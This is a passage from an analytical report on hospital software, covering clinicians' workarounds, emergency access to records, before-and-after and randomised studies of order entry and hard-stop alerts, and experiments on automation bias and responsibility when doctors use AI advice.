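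Half of the 49 ratings for safety are negative, but each rating depends on what the workaround is compared with. One doctor wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of prednisone a day, or one and a half tablets. The software offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg, so he ordered 2.5 mg and wrote the correct dose in several text fields. Blijleven and colleagues rate this workaround as worse on all three counts. It is certainly worse than using software that accepts the right dose, and the doctor was sure that it would cause an error one day. But with the software he had, the alternative was to order the wrong dose without a note. The hospital had limited the options to match its pharmacy's stock, so much of the risk came from that policy.

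Other workarounds in the study were hazardous even by the fairer comparison. A "do not resuscitate" order was valid for up to a year, but hospital policy required doctors to enter it again at each admission because patients can change their minds without saying so. Some patients came in every week, and doctors thought it a waste of time to keep entering the order. A doctor who skipped this step risked withholding resuscitation from a patient who now wanted it.

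Workarounds can also cause trouble for other staff. Doctors who wanted to add comments to their patient lists discovered they could use a field the software company had created for newborn intensive care. The idea spread quickly among other specialists, which annoyed the newborn unit's staff because their own records were filling up with other people's notes.

Because Blijleven and colleagues chose prominent examples, a hospital cannot use the table to work out what share of all its workarounds are harmful. The table also counts a workaround that one doctor used once the same as one that nearly everyone used every day.

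### Emergency access to records

A hospital's software also controls who can open a patient's record. Permissions usually depend on a person's role, and many systems include an emergency override for clinicians. The software logs each override for later review.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

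If many people in many departments need the emergency route, the most likely explanation is that the ordinary permissions do not fit their work. In that case, the software's assumptions about who looks after whom are wrong. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules and that permissions should follow the process of care. *Fact sheet 14*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, describes one way to do this. Staff get access to a patient's record only after a decision to treat that patient, so access depends more on their involvement with the patient than on their job title.

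A high rate could also come from curiosity or habit. Someone snooping on a neighbour may press the same button that a doctor uses as an override when a patient is unconscious, and only the later review protects the neighbour's privacy. Blijleven and colleagues mention staff who avoid security checks by working in an "emergency mode" when there is no emergency. The hospital should suspect misuse if a few people account for most of the exceptions, or if many people open one celebrity's record. Widespread use more likely means that permissions are badly set.

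A high rate of exceptions weakens the safeguard, because an auditor can investigate ten a week but not thousands, and improper ones are easier to miss among so many proper ones. Better permissions would protect patients' privacy as well as save staff time. But the rate can also be low when permissions are poor, because staff can borrow a colleague's login, which leaves no exception in the log.

### Nurses' own reasons

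Not all nurses defend their workarounds. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) studied how nurses on six wards in two Australian hospitals felt about their workarounds with electronic medication systems. The research covered 91 shifts, interviews and focus groups, with 113 participants in all. The researchers first mapped the official steps for giving a medicine so they could recognise departures and ask about them.

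Most nurses said workarounds were necessary, but they disliked departing from policy and wanted to be good nurses. They saw a workaround both as the mark of an expert and as a rule violation that put patients and themselves at risk. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds, although the researchers routinely saw them. A hospital that relied on a questionnaire would therefore probably undercount workarounds, and nurses who feel they must deny the practice can hardly discuss how to make it safer.

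Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, interviewed 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital, all with at least two years' experience. The nurses described too little time, emergencies, and a personal responsibility that they felt entitled them to decide. One sometimes ignored the protocol because "thirty seconds seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". Another said that if a patient fell, she would think of the person before she thought of disinfecting her hands.

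The second reason is much better than the first. When a patient is on the floor, the nurse's duties conflict, and few people would want the nurse to wash their hands before helping. Saving thirty seconds may help another patient, but that reason can justify skipping almost any step on almost any day. Some of the nurses also spent the journey home trying to remember whether they had worn gloves or written something down. People who cannot remember whether they skipped a step probably did not think carefully about it at the time, so considered expert judgement can explain only some departures from the rules.

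### Telling a repair from a hazard

Two nurses can skip the same scan for different reasons and leave identical records. One finds the wristband soaked, asks the patient's name and date of birth, checks them against the prescription and treats a dangerous infection on time. The other is in a hurry and relies on her memory. Both nurses choose "wristband unreadable" from the menu, and both patients may recover.

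The logged reasons for overrides are seldom specific. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides that Koppel and colleagues could classify, they attributed 24,620 to scanning failures for which the nurse had not specified whether the problem was the barcode, the scanner or something else. The logs also did not record what would have happened to the patient if the nurse had waited.

Managers can also make the log less accurate by acting on it. If a hospital disciplines nurses for overrides, a nurse can lower her count by scanning the copied barcode on the doorframe, which weakens the check. Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching staff instead of punishing them, and making the official procedure easier than the workaround. The second recommendation is harder to carry out. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, still lists unusable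 barcodes, interruptions and software that fits badly with clinical work among the obstacles.

To tell workarounds that repair a problem from those that create a hazard, a hospital would need to record, for a sample of them, which step the nurse skipped, what prevented her from following it, how long the official procedure would have taken, and whether she made the same check another way. It would also need to know what happened to the patient and to any other patient who waited longer as a result. An observer could collect most of this for a few hundred doses, but not for the 300,000 in a month of logs.

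The hospital would then need a comparison, and equipment failures offer one because a flat battery stops careful and careless nurses alike from scanning. If medication errors on the same ward rise when the scanners are down, the hospital can estimate roughly how many errors scanning prevents, provided that the failures do not happen mainly on busy shifts. To estimate how a workaround affects patients, it could compare those whose nurse went ahead without a readable wristband with similar patients whose nurse waited for a new one, and count late doses as well as wrong ones.

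Reviewers who judge the individual cases should not know the patient's outcome. Two studies in the 2013 review by Debono and colleagues found that health workers judged an improvisation more favourably when the patient did well. Reviewers with the same bias would class a hazard as a repair when the patient happened to do well, and make the opposite error when the patient happened to do badly.

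## Before-and-after studies and trials of stricter software

The program that refuses the nurse's order in the chemotherapy clinic is imaginary, but hospitals have compared what happened to patients before and after they installed computerised order entry, which has doctors prescribe drugs and request tests on a screen instead of on paper. These comparisons come closest to a direct test of the prediction that a service becomes less dependable when software blocks workarounds its staff relied on. Several come from children's hospitals, where a short delay can matter a great deal to a very sick child.

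### Deaths after a six-day switch

In late 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced order entry throughout the hospital in six days, hoping to reduce medical errors and deaths. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children who came there from other hospitals in the 13 months before the change and the five months after it. The death rate rose from 2.8% (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.6% (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

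Han and colleagues adjusted for other influences on a child's chances of survival, because the children who arrived after the switch might have been sicker to begin with. The odds of death were still 3.3 times as high after the switch (plausible range 1.9 to 5.6). The range is wide because the study included only 75 deaths, but even its lower end is well above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

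The most common explanation is delay. Christopher Longhurst, a paediatrician in charge of clinical computing at a Stanford children's hospital, says in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that Pittsburgh's staff had been able to write orders before a child arrived, but the new system required the child to be in the building first. Ordering also took longer. Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's main authors, says in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* that writing an order on paper took seconds, whereas an order for a child entering intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. If the first drug made the child worse, the doctor might be unable to order another for a while because the pharmacist was using the record. A nurse at the bedside, who could previously take drugs from a dispensing cabinet and make them up immediately, now had to wait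 for the order to go through the system.

An order written before the patient arrives resembles the unsigned order in the chemotherapy clinic, because in both cases somebody starts work before the formal conditions are met. However, nothing suggests that the Pittsburgh staff were breaking a rule. Ordering ahead and preparing drugs at the bedside may well have been official procedure rather than workarounds. The study is therefore better evidence about losing a fast route to treatment than about losing an informal one.

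Carcillo would have liked doctors to be able to bypass the system when a child needed drugs quickly. He thought the hospital would reply that it might as well not have the system if doctors could do that. This is one doctor's guess about his managers, but it describes fairly well how the doctors' accountability no longer matched their power. They still had to answer for a child in shock, and they had lost some of their means of treating the child quickly.

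2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* reports that injuries from medicines fell significantly at the hospital after the change, so the software seems to have done what its buyers wanted. Managers who looked only at those injuries would have judged the project a success.

### What else changed at the same time

A before-and-after study compares two periods, and anything else that differed between them could explain the result, a problem called confounding. The problem is acute in Pittsburgh because the hospital changed so much at once. In a letter responding to the study, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) list five changes. The hospital stopped staff from communicating orders until the patient was present and registered. It moved medicine dispensing from a satellite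 pharmacy to a central one. Nurses and doctors were further apart while doctors wrote orders. The software was new, and people's roles changed to support it.

A hospital could make some of these changes while keeping its paper forms, so the deaths cannot be attributed to the software alone. This matters more to the company that sold the software than to the argument about workarounds, which concerns what staff can do as well as what is on the screen. Most of the changes probably slowed treatment or made it harder for a doctor and nurse to work things out together. But the study cannot show which changes caused the harm, or whether one would have been harmless without the others.

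Season is a more difficult confounder. The five months with the software ran from about November to March, while the 13 months without it included a summer. Airway problems and infections were among the most common reasons for transferring a child, and both could easily be worse in winter. The researchers could adjust only for differences in illness that they had measured. Comparing the five months with the same months a year earlier would have been fairer, though it would have left even fewer deaths to count.

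The harm may also have been temporary. Longhurst says that the whole increase came from the first three months and that the hospital later reversed it. Han and colleagues acknowledged that five months might show only the adjustment that follows any sweeping change. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a commentary on the study, points out that clinicians were trained three months before the launch, long enough to forget some of what they had learned.

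"Adjustment" could mean several things. Doctors may have learned to use the screens. The hospital also gradually built order sets, prepared groups of orders that save doctors from entering each one, and these may have helped. *Increased mortality after CPOE implementation* (LinuxMedNews, 2005) reports that it had none for intensive care at the launch. Or staff may have found new ways round the software, as Dobson and colleagues expected people in the chemotherapy clinic to do. Any of these could have lowered the death rate, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right. If it is the third, the hospital recovered partly by recreating what it had abolished, and a manager who tightened the rules could bring the problem back.

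### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in its intensive care unit over the following 13 months. The hospital's leaders had first talked to their counterparts in Pittsburgh. Seattle used order sets to make ordering quicker, stressed that doctors and nurses should still speak face to face, and kept a way to obtain medicines outside the system in an emergency, the kind of exception that Carcillo expected his own hospital to refuse.

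The Seattle results do not show that the emergency route prevented deaths, because the confounding is as bad there as in Pittsburgh. Seattle took several precautions together, and the order sets alone might have been enough. The patients also differed, since one study followed children arriving from other hospitals and the other followed an intensive care unit. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, a discussion by seven specialists in order entry, conclude that the two studies do not contradict each other and are "almost non-comparable".

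Findings of no change also need careful interpretation when deaths are rare. *Mortality before and after initiation*, another study of children, concludes that deaths did not increase when a hospital introduced order entry. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, which would mean fewer deaths, but the plausible range ran from 0.32 to 1.57. The odds of death could therefore have fallen by two thirds or risen by more than half, though a threefold rise is very unlikely. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a study of an emergency department, also found no change in mortality. Together, these results are good evidence that what happened in Pittsburgh was avoidable, but much weaker evidence that order entry is harmless, because studies of this size could easily miss a small increase in deaths.

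Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, Longhurst's hospital at Stanford, started order entry in November 2007. Stanford Medicine (2010) reports that its mortality rate was 20% lower over the next 18 months, or two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges. The plausible range for the reduction was 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been almost nothing. The researchers had records of nearly 100,000 discharges going back to 2001. They compared the hospital's deaths with the number expected from 42 similar hospitals, which guards against mistaking a general improvement in children's medicine for an effect of the software.

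It does not rule out the effect of other improvements at the hospital itself. During the same period, Stanford introduced rapid response teams, changed its intensive care staffing and started a training programme for new nurses. Longhurst stresses that his result is a correlation, and the same caution should apply to Pittsburgh. The average also covers every kind of inpatient. If ordering became slower for a few children arriving by ambulance and faster for everyone else, deaths across the hospital could fall while those children did worse.

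Stanford's preparations, which Longhurst describes in Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010), are more informative than its death rate. The hospital planned for 18 months, created 300 order sets, and ran the software alongside the paper process before relying on it. It sent warnings about drug interactions to pharmacists instead of doctors, because doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them. The switch was still a "big bang", so the speed of the changeover in Pittsburgh may have mattered less than the lack of preparation.

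Stanford also recognised that the software's required steps did not suit critically ill premature babies, whom staff could not register in the system fast enough. It kept paper orders for these patients for six months, until the steps were workable for them. Nobody can say whether this saved a baby's life. *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"* (Sittig, Ash and colleagues, 2006) argues that the Pittsburgh study describes problems found in many hospitals. Stanford's experience supports this view, because registration had also stopped Pittsburgh's doctors from ordering ahead.

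The speed of treatment may explain both results. Pittsburgh had fewer injuries from medicines but more deaths. At Stanford, deaths fell and urgent medicines reached patients 20% sooner after the change, but the rate of injuries from medicines, already low, did not fall significantly. If delay was the real danger at both hospitals, whether order entry helps or harms patients depends on whether it speeds up or slows urgent treatment, whatever it does for the accuracy of prescriptions. This is plausible, but the researchers at both hospitals arrived at their explanations after seeing the results.

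Longhurst concludes that the software matters less than how a hospital introduces it. He cites simulations in American hospitals that tested whether ordering systems caught dangerous prescriptions. The six best-performing hospitals had six different suppliers, some of which also had customers among the worst performers. Longhurst had a reason to favour this explanation, because he had been responsible for a successful introduction. His explanation still fits the argument about built-in responsibility models, because a hospital chooses many of the permissions and required steps when it configures the software.

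### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Researchers can deal with confounding by randomly assigning who uses the stricter software, so that other influences, such as the season or a new nursing programme, affect both groups about equally. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania did this with a warning about warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

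Clinicians ignore most pop-up warnings, so the Pennsylvania researchers tried a stronger alert. It blocked the order and told the clinician that prescribing the two drugs together was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could get past it by telephoning the pharmacist or by entering one particular reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia. The alert was therefore nearly a hard stop, which *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines as an alert that prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it.

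Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The researchers assigned 985 clinicians at two hospitals to the new alert and 986 to the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist rang the prescriber about the risk. They counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the software would have shown an alert. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert.

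The ten-minute limit probably exaggerates the alert's effect. The alert appeared at once, but a pharmacist might take more than ten minutes to telephone, and a doctor who changed the prescription after the call would still count as a failure. Even so, the limit is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points, and random assignment makes confounding an unlikely cause, so the trial establishes that blocking an order changes what clinicians do.

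The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill and needed it to prevent infection, did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alert's wording may have contributed. It included instructions for getting the antibiotic urgently, but the only instruction for clinicians ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic. Clinicians whose patients needed both drugs could still have called the pharmacist, but the alert did not mention this option.

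The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six months, about a month before it was due to end. The board initially had the opposite concern, because it was so sure the alert would work that it doubted whether denying it to the control group was ethical. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. This is limited reassurance, because even if such a delay injured one patient in four, four patients would all escape injury nearly a third of the time.

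The evidence of harm also has a weakness, because the researchers looked for delays that were likely or certain to have resulted from the alert, and patients in the control group could not have had such delays. Those patients may have missed doses for other reasons that nobody counted. The researchers also did not review how many patients bled after taking both drugs. Strom and Schinnar therefore say it is unclear whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. The board's decision was defensible under uncertainty, but it does not prove that the alert was worse for patients overall.

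Only 55 of the 985 clinicians assigned to the alert ever triggered it. The alert involved just 52 patients, so four delays amount to about one in 13, which makes them look more serious. Clinicians complied most in the first three months, but because so few triggered the alert, too many interruptions are a less likely explanation for the later decline. According to TechTarget, one study in the review by Powers and colleagues found that staff accepted hard stops and attributed this to their rarity. The Pennsylvania alert was also rare, but its effect still declined, perhaps because some clinicians learned what to say to the pharmacist.

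After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call when a doctor orders both drugs. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year still receive the combination, sometimes for good reason. The pharmacist's call changes fewer prescriptions, but it lets the doctor explain the patient's circumstances and get an answer immediately.

The researchers discovered the delays in the trial because they checked for them every month and an independent board had the power to stop the alert. If a hospital had installed the alert without these safeguards, its logs would have shown fewer dangerous combinations, and each delay might have looked like one doctor's oversight.

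### Checks that reduce errors

Strict software can also make care safer. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compares hospital units before and after they began using barcodes to check medicines. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. The error rate, excluding doses given early or late, was 11.5% without barcodes and 6.8% with them. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient, and the rate of these errors fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

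Because observers watched the nurses instead of relying on the software's logs, any mistake that followed a skipped scan still counted. The result therefore describes barcode checking as nurses used it, including any workarounds. This was another before-and-after study, and the observers presumably knew which units had scanners, which could have influenced what they noticed. But the observers recorded hundreds of errors in each group, so chance is a much smaller problem than in the studies of deaths. Most of these errors would never have killed anyone. The study measured potential harm, so it does not show how many patients avoided an injury.

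The same units stopped making mistakes when transcribing doctors' orders. Without the system, 6.1% of transcriptions had contained an error. The errors probably stopped because the software passed on each order without anyone having to copy it. Here automation made a repair unnecessary, since nurses no longer had to spot their colleagues' copying errors.

Medicines also arrived late or early less often, so the extra check did not slow the nurses down in the way that order entry seems to have slowed Pittsburgh's doctors. One difference may be what the software had to check. A scanner can usually establish in seconds whether a tablet matches a prescription. Deciding whether a patient needs warfarin and an antibiotic despite the risk requires a judgement about that patient, and the Pennsylvania software did not have the information to make it. A strict check is easier to defend when the software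 has the information it needs, provided that the nurse can still give the medicine when a barcode is torn.

Other evidence favours order entry. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled six studies that measured preventable injuries from medicines, and found about half as many with order entry as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, plausible range 0.31 to 0.71). The review is open to the same kind of doubt as the Pittsburgh result, because most of the 16 studies in its wider analysis used before-and-after designs. It does not refute that result, since it excluded studies of children, and the two are consistent anyway because injuries from medicines fell in Pittsburgh too.

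Software that reduces errors does not always reduce injuries. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of a children's hospital where order entry reduced the serious medication errors that reached patients but not the overall number of injuries from medicines.

### Alerts based on predictions

The Pennsylvania software could determine when to show its alert by checking the patient's record for both drugs. Alerts from a learned model are less certain because they depend on an estimate, such as that a patient is likely to deteriorate, which may be wrong before anyone considers what to do.

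*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published up to February 2025. Of the 20 that evaluated a system's use or performance, eight tested it live or on new patients as they arrived, and seven relied only on old records. Testing on old records can show how often the model would have been right, but not what staff would have done with its advice or whether a false alarm would have delayed somebody's treatment. The review found that successful adoption depended more consistently on how well a system fitted the records software and staff's work than on the accuracy of its algorithm alone.

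One model in the review predicted risk among patients at two Australian emergency departments. Its most interpretable version flagged 10.8% of the patients who had the outcome it was built to predict and correctly left 98.1% of the others unflagged. Suppose that 50 patients in every 1,000 have the outcome. The model would flag about five of them, miss the other 45, and flag about 18 patients without the outcome. These flags might be useful as messages that a doctor can dismiss. If the software instead blocked a step in a patient's care until a senior colleague approved it, more than three quarters of the delays would be false alarms, and the treating doctor would have to explain the wait.

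## Experiments on responsibility and the quality of decisions

The Pennsylvania trial showed that an alert can change what doctors prescribe. It did not measure whether doctors felt less responsible once the software had blocked an order, or how a court would have judged a doctor who bypassed the alert. Researchers have studied questions like these in simulations, where they can vary how much choice participants have, or what participants are told about who is responsible, and keep everything else the same.

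The experiments measure how responsible people feel, how other people judge them, and how often they decide correctly. These do not always go together. For example, a surgeon can feel responsible for a death that nobody could have prevented, and a careless doctor may escape blame because the patient recovered. None of these measurements establishes who ought to answer for a harm.

### Overseeing a drone with one option or six

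In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos, with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Thirty seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as the camera failing or the wind becoming too strong. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

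The screen showed six actions in each situation, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, four, two or one. A simulated AI system had greyed out the others as unsafe. In the first nine situations, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

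Over the first nine situations, participants with one action made more correct decisions than any other group, and made them faster. They also felt less responsible for the final crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility.

The one-action group's accuracy resulted from the design, because the participants only had to press the one button that worked. If the software had offered the wrong action in one situation out of ten, none of them could have saved the drone in that situation. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a hard stop improves decisions when the software is always right, but it does not show what happens when the software is sometimes wrong.

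It is more surprising that removing some of the wrong actions made so little difference, since somebody guessing between two actions would be right half the time, against one time in six with the full list. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the wrong actions left available were the ones people in a previous study had chosen most often. The software had therefore removed mistakes that few people would have made. It may still have helped beginners a little. In the first situation, the group with two actions was right about 15 percentage points more often than the group with six, but this gap had closed by the ninth.

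The responsibility ratings are harder to interpret. No participant could have prevented the final crash, but those with six actions felt more responsible for it than those with one. This suggests that an apparent choice is enough to make people feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which make no practical difference. An overseer might then accept responsibility for a failure she could not have prevented, making it easier for an organisation to blame her.

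Recent mistakes could also explain the ratings. The final crash must have been the first for most of the one-action group, whereas many people in the other groups had already crashed drones by choosing badly. Someone who has made three bad choices may well assume that the next crash is also her fault. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of choosing badly.

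The statement "I was responsible for the crash" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the participant caused the crash or that she should answer for it, and the theory behind the workaround argument depends on distinguishing the two. The one-action group gave lower ratings to statements such as "I caused the drone to crash", so their answers about responsibility may partly reflect a reasonable belief that they did less to cause the crash. The questionnaire asked participants how far they were to blame and whether they deserved punishment, but the paper does not report results for these questions.

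The paper also doesn't settle whether people with less choice transfer responsibility to the software. According to its abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. In the results, however, ratings of the system's responsibility differ significantly between the groups with one and six actions, while ratings of the developer's do not. Faas and colleagues write that the one-action group's judgements of the system "varied more", but they don't say whether they were higher or lower. The test they used compares the level of the ratings rather than their spread, so one group probably rated the system's responsibility higher than the other did.

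Participants could also refuse every available action. The one-action group did so 22 times in about 700 decisions, compared with 11, 6 and 11 times in the groups with two, four and six actions. These add up to 50, but the paper's discussion gives the total as 44. In the first nine situations, refusing the only action meant crashing a drone that the action would have saved, so this was a poor kind of override. The numbers are small, but they may mean that a few people would rather do nothing than approve a decision they had no part in.

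### When the advice is wrong

The drone overseers who had only one available action could not correct the software. A doctor who can reject a recommendation may still accept a wrong one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to studies of aviation.

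The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

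A trial in Pakistan tested automation bias in doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including practice in evaluating its output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The researchers randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the chatbot's original advice, while the other got advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

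Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The errors lowered the average even though some doctors did not look at the chatbot's advice; according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted it.

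The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but some of the difference may not be automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, while the other group had it on only three. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had to solve those three cases alone, and might have scored lower than a colleague whom the chatbot had helped. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from accepting wrong answers rather than lacking correct ones.

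A different design avoids this problem by asking each doctor for an answer before and after seeing the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 46 dermatology doctors, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The AI searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then gave an answer with links to its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

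The advice therefore did much more good than harm overall. But when the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer about 35% of the time. The rate was 65% when the doctor thought that at least one source supported the AI's answer, and 8% otherwise. These percentages come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomise which wrong answers would look well supported, so some doctors may have found the sources convincing because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the usual recommendation to show clinicians the evidence. A doctor who has to justify a decision to colleagues wants a source to cite, and she can use one that seems to support a wrong answer to justify a mistake.

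Rates of automation bias can vary widely with the denominator researchers use. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The equivalent figure for the dermatology doctors is 17 of 736, or about 2%. (The AI was right in the other six cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one.) Both percentages are far below the 35%, but their denominators include all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Such figures help a hospital estimate how many patients wrong advice will affect, but a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know how often they catch them.

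Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent in the tissue experiment, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The effort of correcting an error may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Many hospital programs also make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, since accepting takes one click and rejecting requires the user to give a reason.

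The choice of participants also affects an experiment's result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. The Pakistani and dermatology studies show that doctors can be biased too, but a doctor answering questions online may take less care than she would with a patient in the room.

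### Telling doctors that they are responsible

If doctors sometimes accept wrong advice because they do not check it, an obvious remedy is to remind them that they will have to answer for the decision. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 105 licensed doctors, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They analysed the responses of the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each of four groups.

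The doctors diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, half easy and half difficult. For each case, a doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw advice from GPT-5.2. If the advice differed from her diagnosis, she could revise both her diagnosis and her confidence rating. Before starting, doctors in three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. The statement made the clinician fully responsible, divided responsibility equally, or introduced what Liu and Wu call a dynamic structure, in which reminders about responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group saw the same cases and advice, but no statement or reminders.

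| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) |

In the last row, the proportion of correct diagnoses is 0.125 higher in the dynamic group than in the control group, or one and a quarter more cases out of ten. With only 24 doctors in each group, this estimate is imprecise. The standard deviation of doctors' individual scores, a measure of how widely they varied, was 0.105 in the dynamic group and 0.169 in the control group. The standard error, which estimates how far chance could move the difference, is therefore √(0.105²/24 + 0.169²/24), or about 0.041. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of 0.125, from 0.043 to 0.207, so the true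 benefit could plausibly be less than half a case in ten or slightly more than two.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Liu and Wu compared six pairs of groups on each outcome, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. But they report a p-value of 0.004 for this comparison, and multiplying it by six to correct for this gives 0.024, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

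Doctors told they were fully responsible had almost the same average accuracy as the control group, and Liu and Wu suggest that pressure from liability alone may not be enough to overcome doctors' biases. But the effect is unclear, because the interval ranges from an improvement of nearly ten percentage points to a reduction of nearly nine. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of real liability, since the patient was imaginary and the doctors could not be sued.

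It is also unclear whether the dynamic group did better because its reminders mentioned responsibility. A reminder at the moment of disagreement also gives a doctor a reason to stop and think, and a message that didn't mention responsibility might have done the same. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives some support to this. In that trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate the chatbot was on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them information about whether the advice was right, which a reminder about responsibility does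 not, so the two interventions are not equivalent. But the trial shows that a message about the specific case can improve decisions without changing who is responsible for them.

Doctors in both the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but the equal group had the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group the highest. This is puzzling because, if the AI was usually right, changing more answers to match it should have helped both groups. Perhaps the dynamic group was better at choosing which advice to accept, but Liu and Wu do not say how often GPT-5.2 was right. They suggest that sharing responsibility made the equal group less careful, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. The experiment changed what doctors read about responsibility and measured how well they decided, but Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not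 measure how responsible the doctors felt, so any role for that feeling is a guess.

### An implausibly good score for confidence

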